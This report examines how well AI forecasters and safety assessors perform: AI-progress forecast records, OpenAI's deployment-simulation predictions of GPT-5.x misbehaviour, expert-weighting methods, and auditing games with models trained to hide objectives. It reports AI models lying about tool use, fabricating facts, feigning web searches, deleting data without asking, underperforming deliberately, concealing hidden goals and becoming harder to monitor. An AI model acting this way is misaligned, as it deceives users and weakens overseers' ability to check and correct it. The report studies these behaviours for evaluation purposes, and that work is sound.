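Cotra also made ten predictions about particular achievements, two in each of five categories. In each pair, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If these probabilities were well calibrated, about five of the ten predictions should come true. Cotra found in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that two clearly had by 13 August. A model had finished a Pokémon game at roughly the pace of a ten-year-old, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the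 2026 mathematical olympiad.

Two more had arguably come true. AI could probably make a simple visual novel from a short prompt, and it had proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, though perhaps it could not yet write them up well enough to publish. It was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Overall, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

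Cotra used two AI models for much of the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether an AI agent had yet organised a child's birthday party. One answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. The question didn't specify what evidence would settle it, although it had seemed definite in January.

Cotra didn't automatically raise the probability of more extreme outcomes, such as the full automation of AI research. The ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Faster progress on them is therefore limited evidence about work that is hard to specify.

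### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and "AI 2027"

The best-known appeal to a track record in AI forecasting rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. In 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, introduced it by citing the success of the 2021 story, writing "He got it all right" in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) before listing exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years early, and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen.

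A reader on the forum LessWrong checked the record more systematically in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), extracting everything in the 2021 scenario that could count as a prediction about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

These figures add up to 19 right out of 35, although the post elsewhere counts 33 predictions. The fall in accuracy over time is unsurprising, since later years are harder to predict. Kokotajlo also meant the scenario as one way things might go, not as a list of forecasts. The result is impressive for something written a year before ChatGPT.

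The grading was rough, however. The grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition, and some predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". The grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who is also an author of "AI 2027", though Lifland didn't review them all carefully. When OpenAI's o3-mini graded the predictions without web access, its scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The grader considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the furthest off, but a commenter thought it was completely right.

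Nobody also compared the predictions with a naive baseline. The grader rated each prediction's difficulty, and rated every wrong one as at least speculative, but nobody had collected other informed people's expectations in 2021. One reader wondered whether the scenario might have been a fairly ordinary view among the few people then following the field closely. Selection matters too, because the 2021 scenario became famous after it started to look right. Alexander seems aware of the role of luck, writing that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time".

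Lifland's record looks better or worse depending on which forecasts one cites. Lifland's prediction for MATH in 2022 missed by even more than the Hypermind crowd's did. Alexander, introducing the team, instead mentions that Lifland ranks first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, a policy research organisation. Both are relevant, but the MATH forecast is closer in subject to a scenario about rapid AI progress.

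"AI 2027" is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill than the 2021 scenario, because people had already singled Kokotajlo out when it appeared. The results so far vary by measure. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Kokotajlo and coauthors estimated that events overall had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, found growth in computing power mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

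Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the "AI 2027" scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks are more than 110 times as long as those AI completes inside either company. Extrapolations from benchmarks are also too high, by factors of 33 and 41. The scenario's most important claims depend on how much research AI can take over, and if Naam is right, being good at predicting benchmark scores does little to prepare forecasters to predict this.

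The team behind the scenario read other evidence the opposite way. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. This surprised them because their own forecasting model, less than three months old, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

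If METR's estimate is right, the 2025 scenario looks accurate and the August 2026 model looks inaccurate, though the same people made both. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario was published. A forecaster who revises often will usually have some version that fits what happened. A fair assessment has to count every version, or only the one that was current on a date fixed in advance.

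People also need independent checks to tell skill from luck, and there are few. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to measure calibration and lacks independent validation of its most influential models.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, is one attempt to build such a record. The institute asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

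Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, and the longest on record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median predictions of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

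The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR had first reported and since revised, though the panel may not have consciously extrapolated that older trend. A doubling time of 129 days would have given about 5.9 hours. Todd, a panel member, predicted six.

Other forecasts by the panel were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted less. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

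A less distinguished group did much better on FrontierMath. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey were mostly early in their careers, and AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The panel's forecast was much too low, even though its members had several more months of information and were predicting a year further ahead. One question isn't enough to establish that the survey group is generally better, but the result is a reason to be wary of relying on credentials or on accuracy in other subjects.

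Forecasts about unsolved mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, Todd reports, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. An assessor who predicted AI's progress on problems with known answers fairly well could still be badly wrong about original discoveries.

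### Whether the direction of error carries over

An assessor's bias may persist from one AI model to the next even when their accuracy doesn't. If forecasters usually underestimate AI progress, one could adjust their next forecast upwards. The record since 2021 offers some support for this, but only for certain kinds of questions.

The table compares median forecasts from the tournament with those from the AI Digest survey. The climate figures are the superforecasters'.

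| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, cost per kg in 2024 | $4.50 | $7.50 | Progress overestimated |
| CO₂ captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.01 | Progress overestimated |
| Cybench (hacking), 2025 | 62% | 82% | Progress underestimated |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Progress underestimated |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research), 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
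| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Progress overestimated |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Growth underestimated |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | Concern overestimated |

The tournament's participants were too pessimistic about AI but far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not have a general habit of underestimating new technology. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about climate technology, where it was slow. On the climate questions, the experts predicted hydrogen at $3.50 per kilogram and 0.60 million tonnes of captured CO₂.

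Errors also differ in direction within AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these biases roughly cancelled out. Prieto doubts that some of the measures other than benchmarks are informative about AI progress. Likewise, experts overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers in early 2025, while other forecasters were underestimating its test scores.

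On benchmarks alone, the direction of forecasters' errors has been fairly stable, but their size has not. A rough test is to add the 11 points by which Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU in 2022 to later forecasts. This would raise their July 2022 median for MMLU the following year from 72.5% to 83.5%, much closer to the actual 86.4%. The same correction barely helps with a different group forecasting different tests three years on. Adding 11 points to the survey's forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified reduces the average error only from 10.1 points to 9.8, because it improves the first two forecasts but worsens the other two.

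Forecasters also learn from their errors, so adjusting their new forecasts to account for past errors can mislead. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first round as a warning not to underestimate progress. If forecasters have already made this adjustment themselves, anyone who makes it again will overcorrect.

Recent underestimates also share a cause, so they aren't independent evidence of a bias. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so forecasts for several benchmarks were all too low. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to expect the faster trend will probably make forecasts that are all too high.

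In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts to the AI progress that followed. But in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Someone who had learned from the tournament to trust experts more, because superforecasters had been too cautious about AI, would now be favouring the more cautious group.

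## OpenAI's advance predictions of misbehaviour in GPT-5 models

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, which benchmark forecasts don't cover. OpenAI's method for predicting this is called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the method's predictions with what happened after the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The assessor here is a prediction method, and the OpenAI researchers who built it also scored it.

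### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Have a grader, the earlier model GPT-5 Thinking, mark each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it marks is the predicted rate.
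5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

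OpenAI uses the same grader for the predicted and observed rates, which makes the comparison fair but can hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all harassment both in simulation and in real use, the prediction will still look accurate. The record therefore measures OpenAI's ability to predict how often its grader will flag misbehaviour.

The researchers compared the method with two baselines. The naive one assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's existing adversarial test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. To convert scores on this test into rates of misbehaviour in real use, the researchers fitted a line for each category, using the scores and real rates of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the test covers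 only nine of the categories.

### Blind and retrospective predictions

Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were blind. The researchers ran the simulations of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, around the time of the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April.

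After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. One had made the adversarial baseline too weak. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, making the naive baseline look worse than it was. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better than each baseline. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the baseline.

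| Predictions | Beat "same rate as GPT-5.2" | p | Beat adversarial prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised set, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the inputs | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the last result against adversarial prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, because they corrected their mistakes after seeing the outcomes. If they hadn't found the mistakes, they would have reported a much stronger result.

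The April revision also didn't improve every prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted a harassment rate equivalent to 46.6 per 100,000 turns. The revised prediction was 36.5, and the actual rate was 63.4.

### How close the predictions came

Across 60 predictions, one for each category at each of the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 turns but produced extremist content in fewer than five, and GPT-5.2 had a similar gap. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between predictions and outcomes. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the predictions would have given about 0.87.

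According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the predictions for GPT-5.4 would have given nearly the same median error.

The table shows some of the best and worst predictions for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 turns.

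| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

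The method did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. To predict the direction, the researchers simulated both the old and new models and compared the simulated rates, so any bias that affected both equally cancelled out. In the nine categories that the adversarial test also covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 over the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the adversarial test for seven.

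Three of the adversarial test's six misses were in the extremism category. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so their scores were tied while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Outside that category, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the adversarial test in seven. The simulation's advantage therefore came partly from the extremism prompts having become too easy.

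If the 13 cases were independent, getting 12 right would imply a 95% lower bound of 68% on the method's accuracy at predicting direction. But the rates tended to move together, and most of the large changes were increases at GPT-5.1 and decreases at GPT-5.2. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind predictions for GPT-5.4, though the simulation got all four right. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in eight of 14 cases, which is about the rate expected by chance.

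### Why stable periods cannot reveal skill

Overall, the simulation did not beat the prediction that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers scored each prediction by how surprising the observed number of cases would be if the predicted rate were true, and averaged the scores over the categories. Common kinds of misbehaviour count for more under this rule because they produce more cases. The simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

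The simulation outperformed the naive baseline more often in categories whose rates changed more. It was closer than the baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less.

This pattern follows largely from how the naive baseline works. It copies the old rate, so its error always equals the change. If a rate rises from 10 to 11, the baseline is off by a factor of only 1.1, and a method that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 will usually do worse. If the rate triples, the same method will usually do better. If the rate doesn't change, the baseline is exactly right and no method can beat it.

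When little changes between models, an assessor's record can't show whether they understand the models or are just repeating their last answer. This applies to human assessors too. An evaluation team that has correctly called five similar models safe has done no better than someone who copied its first verdict four times. The team may be highly skilled, but its record on those models doesn't show whether it is.

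The eight wins out of 11 also call for some caution. The count covers only categories that changed, which are those where the naive baseline did badly, and nobody could have picked those categories before the release. A method with an even chance of winning each category would win at least eight of the 11 about 11% of the time. The tripling in lying about tools is more persuasive, because the simulation predicted the direction and nearly the exact size of a large change.

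A new release isn't always a new test of the assessor, either. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions and settings during those weeks. But the largest changes in rate tended to come between models, so a few categories at each release provide most of the evidence about the assessor's skill.

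### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The four other predictions for GPT-5.4 that were off by more than a factor of two were also too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety forecast.

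OpenAI had used the March predictions mainly to check for serious deterioration. It concluded that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehaviour. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then tripled, and extremist content increased fivefold from a very low rate. OpenAI hadn't specified how large an increase would count as very significant, so this judgment can't be scored as right or wrong.

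To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered its own users' messages instead of those sent to GPT-5.2. This splits the error into two parts:

predicted rate ÷ actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate)

The two rates in the first bracket both come from simulations of GPT-5.4, so they differ only because users wrote different things. The rates in the second bracket come from the same model and the same conversations, so any difference between them arises because the simulated environment differs from the real product.

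The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment therefore accounts for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was sampling the replies through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a tool, so it was probably more sensitive to this difference than harassment was.

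The largest source of error in these predictions was thus the difference between the test and the product, rather than the difference between old and new users. It is also easier to check in advance, because a developer can simulate the current model on its own past conversations and compare the results with what the model did. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol and found median errors of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. A developer cannot know how users will respond to the new model until those users have it.

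Changes in users' conversations could still matter much more in other comparisons. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were versions of the same chat product, released only months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The predicted rates cover only known kinds of misbehaviour, so the researchers also registered the hypothesis that no new kind would occur in GPT-5.4's real conversations at a rate of about 2.9 or more per 100,000 turns.

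They derived that threshold from the size of the sample. In 700,000 turns, a behaviour that common should appear about 20 times, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that their automated audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour to find. Under those assumptions, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The audit found none, as they had predicted.

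The weak point is the assumption that the audit detects everything that appears ten times. The only evidence for its sensitivity is retrospective. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so they could have known about the behaviour before that release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is only one behaviour, it is fairly common, and the researchers already knew it existed. The blind prediction that GPT-5.4 would show nothing new was correct, but it adds little because a naive baseline would have predicted the same.

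### Whether the simulation looked like a test

Replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that let models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, using real conversations, simulated ones and a range of ordinary tests.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classified the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
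| The model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The simulations closely matched real use, as one would expect when only the last reply in each conversation is simulated. The ordinary tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

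Despite this kind of realism, the simulation's prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, apparently for reasons unrelated to whether the model suspected a test. So even after an evaluation team has dealt with evaluation awareness, it needs to check that its test environment works like the product.

### Repeating the study with older public conversations

Outside assessors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share. They had each new model write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

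The average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private conversations to 2.44-fold with WildChat. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, better than chance but far from reliable. Conversations two or three years old were therefore still quite useful for predicting ordinary chat.

The predictions were much less useful for behaviour involving tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. But in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most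 two user messages, so they rarely resembled an agent's work.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The increase came mostly from concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

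Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Ordinary chat may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or common, minor failures may determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and no comparison with real use outside OpenAI is available to settle the question.

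### Later releases and what the record leaves out

OpenAI has continued to publish predictions of this kind, but the number checked against real outcomes has grown more slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's real rates. GPT-5.4 therefore remained the only release with a published blind check on ordinary chat, and that check tested an older version of the simulation.

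The best evidence outside chat comes from OpenAI's own use of coding agents. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems during a test would be dangerous, so a second model imitates the tools' responses. For GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues gave this second model the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Without these additions, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

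Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used this approach to predict that the model would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real use inside the company found increases of a similar size. This was a harder test than predicting behaviour in ordinary chat. However, some of the conversations in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction didn't rely only on the previous model. The comparison also covered only employees' coding work, not the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that month.

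For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported a fall in monitorability, which is roughly how much a monitor can infer about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The method's misalignment graders have relied on that reasoning, so fewer flags could mean either less misbehaviour or misbehaviour that is harder to see. A later comparison with real use would not show which if it relied on the same kind of grader.

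The study's accuracy figures cover only some uses of one company's models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A criminal seeking help with a weapon might well be in one of the excluded groups.

The method also can't measure rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Replaying more conversations would help with failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with those that depend on a tool or ability that wasn't available when the conversations took place.

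## Testing assessors on cases with known answers

OpenAI could score its predictions about GPT-5.4 only after the release, and only for misbehaviour common enough to show up in a sample. Few released models turn out to have rarer and more serious faults, so an assessor who waits for outcomes may never build a record on them. An examiner can test assessors now on cases with known answers, and can include as many faulty cases as the test needs. But anyone who relies on the scores has to assume that assessors who do well on the test will also do well on real assessments.

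### Calibration questions

Engineers had this problem long before AI. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collected expert judgments for a reactor safety study in 1975, the experts disagreed widely, and nobody could wait for accidents to find out who was right. In 1988, Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a solution now called the classical model of structured expert judgment.

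As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the study is for, and existing data can't settle them. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, an expert gives three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them. The analyst then calculates two scores from the calibration questions:

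- The *calibration score* measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate should miss about one answer in ten. Such an expert would miss three or more out of ten 7% of the time, but five or more only 0.2% of the time, so the score falls quickly as the misses add up.
- The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. Putting a proportion between 5% and 10% is more useful than putting it between 3% and 90%.

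The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores and uses the product to weight their answers to the target questions. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Within a panel, information scores typically vary about threefold and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for an overconfident expert's misses.

In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. Their calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45, and two of the nine received all the weight. Low scores were common across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, although all 320 or so were established in their fields. Peer ratings don't solve the problem either, because in a review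 of six panels, experts' ratings of each other followed experience and publications but not performance.

An AI company could use the method without much trouble. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could have included ten questions about the model's results on internal tests that the respondents hadn't seen. Readers would then have had some basis for trusting one respondent over another.

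### Whether a good score carries over

Expert weights fitted to 13 questions will do well on those same 13. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they set the weights on eight and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. They compared the weighted panel with one in which every expert counted equally.

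The weighted panel did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the weights made no difference. Its combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal panel's on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on held-out questions. Some of that drop is statistical, since good panels are harder to tell from bad ones with two questions than with ten. In one study, from San Diego, the weighted panel scored higher than the equal panel on the questions used to set its weights but lower on held-out ones, however the researchers split them.

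Cooke invented the method, so other researchers' results matter, and some were less favourable. One early check found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant advantage across 40. Both checks removed one question at a time and tested the panel on it. Colson and Cooke argue that this is biased against weighting, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the panel has to answer it. The bias is real, but that doesn't show how large the advantage would have been without it.

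*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies, and weighting gave better results than equal weighting in 42 of them. The gain came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the weighted panels were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. People who want a useful estimate would probably accept that trade-off, but those who need a reliable upper limit on the risk of a catastrophe might not.

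The same researchers also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck could still fully explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

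So some experts are better than others at this, and the difference persists from one calibration question to the next. It is less clear whether it persists on the target questions. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the answers to the target questions in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Cooke and colleagues concede that the cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions if experts differed because of something peculiar to the calibration questions. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who criticised performance weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued in 2015 that only experimental evidence would determine how useful the weights are.

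The choice of calibration questions therefore matters a great deal. General knowledge questions are useless, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores don't predict how they do in their own field. Of the alternatives, Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank predictions about the subject of the target question best and past results from a neighbouring subject worst. Sometimes analysts have no better option than the neighbouring subject. When a parasite had just appeared in a new species of oyster, no data existed, so analysts asked about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

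Hanea and Nane also recommend giving both sets of questions the same form. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. This is a problem for questions about AI risk, because an examiner can easily ask what a model will score on an unpublished test, but someone who predicts the score well may still be poor at judging whether the model has a hidden goal.

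### Planting a fault for others to find

With AI models, the examiner can make the test much closer to the real question by creating the flaw that assessors are supposed to find. A planted-fault model is one that researchers have trained to have a hidden flaw. They usually call it a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with such a model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave the model the hidden objective of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The techniques in the game included making the model write the user's side of a conversation and using sparse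 autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label.

Three successes out of four give a lower bound of only 25% on the success rate of such teams. All four teams also examined the same model, so the game provides only one case from which to generalize to other faults. Success can also depend on access. In another auditing game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, seeing only the models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. And a human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

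### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues dealt with both the single case and the single use. They planted faults in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and had an AI agent audit them. The faults cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers planted it in two ways and, for each, used two methods of training the model not to confess.

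The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the results.

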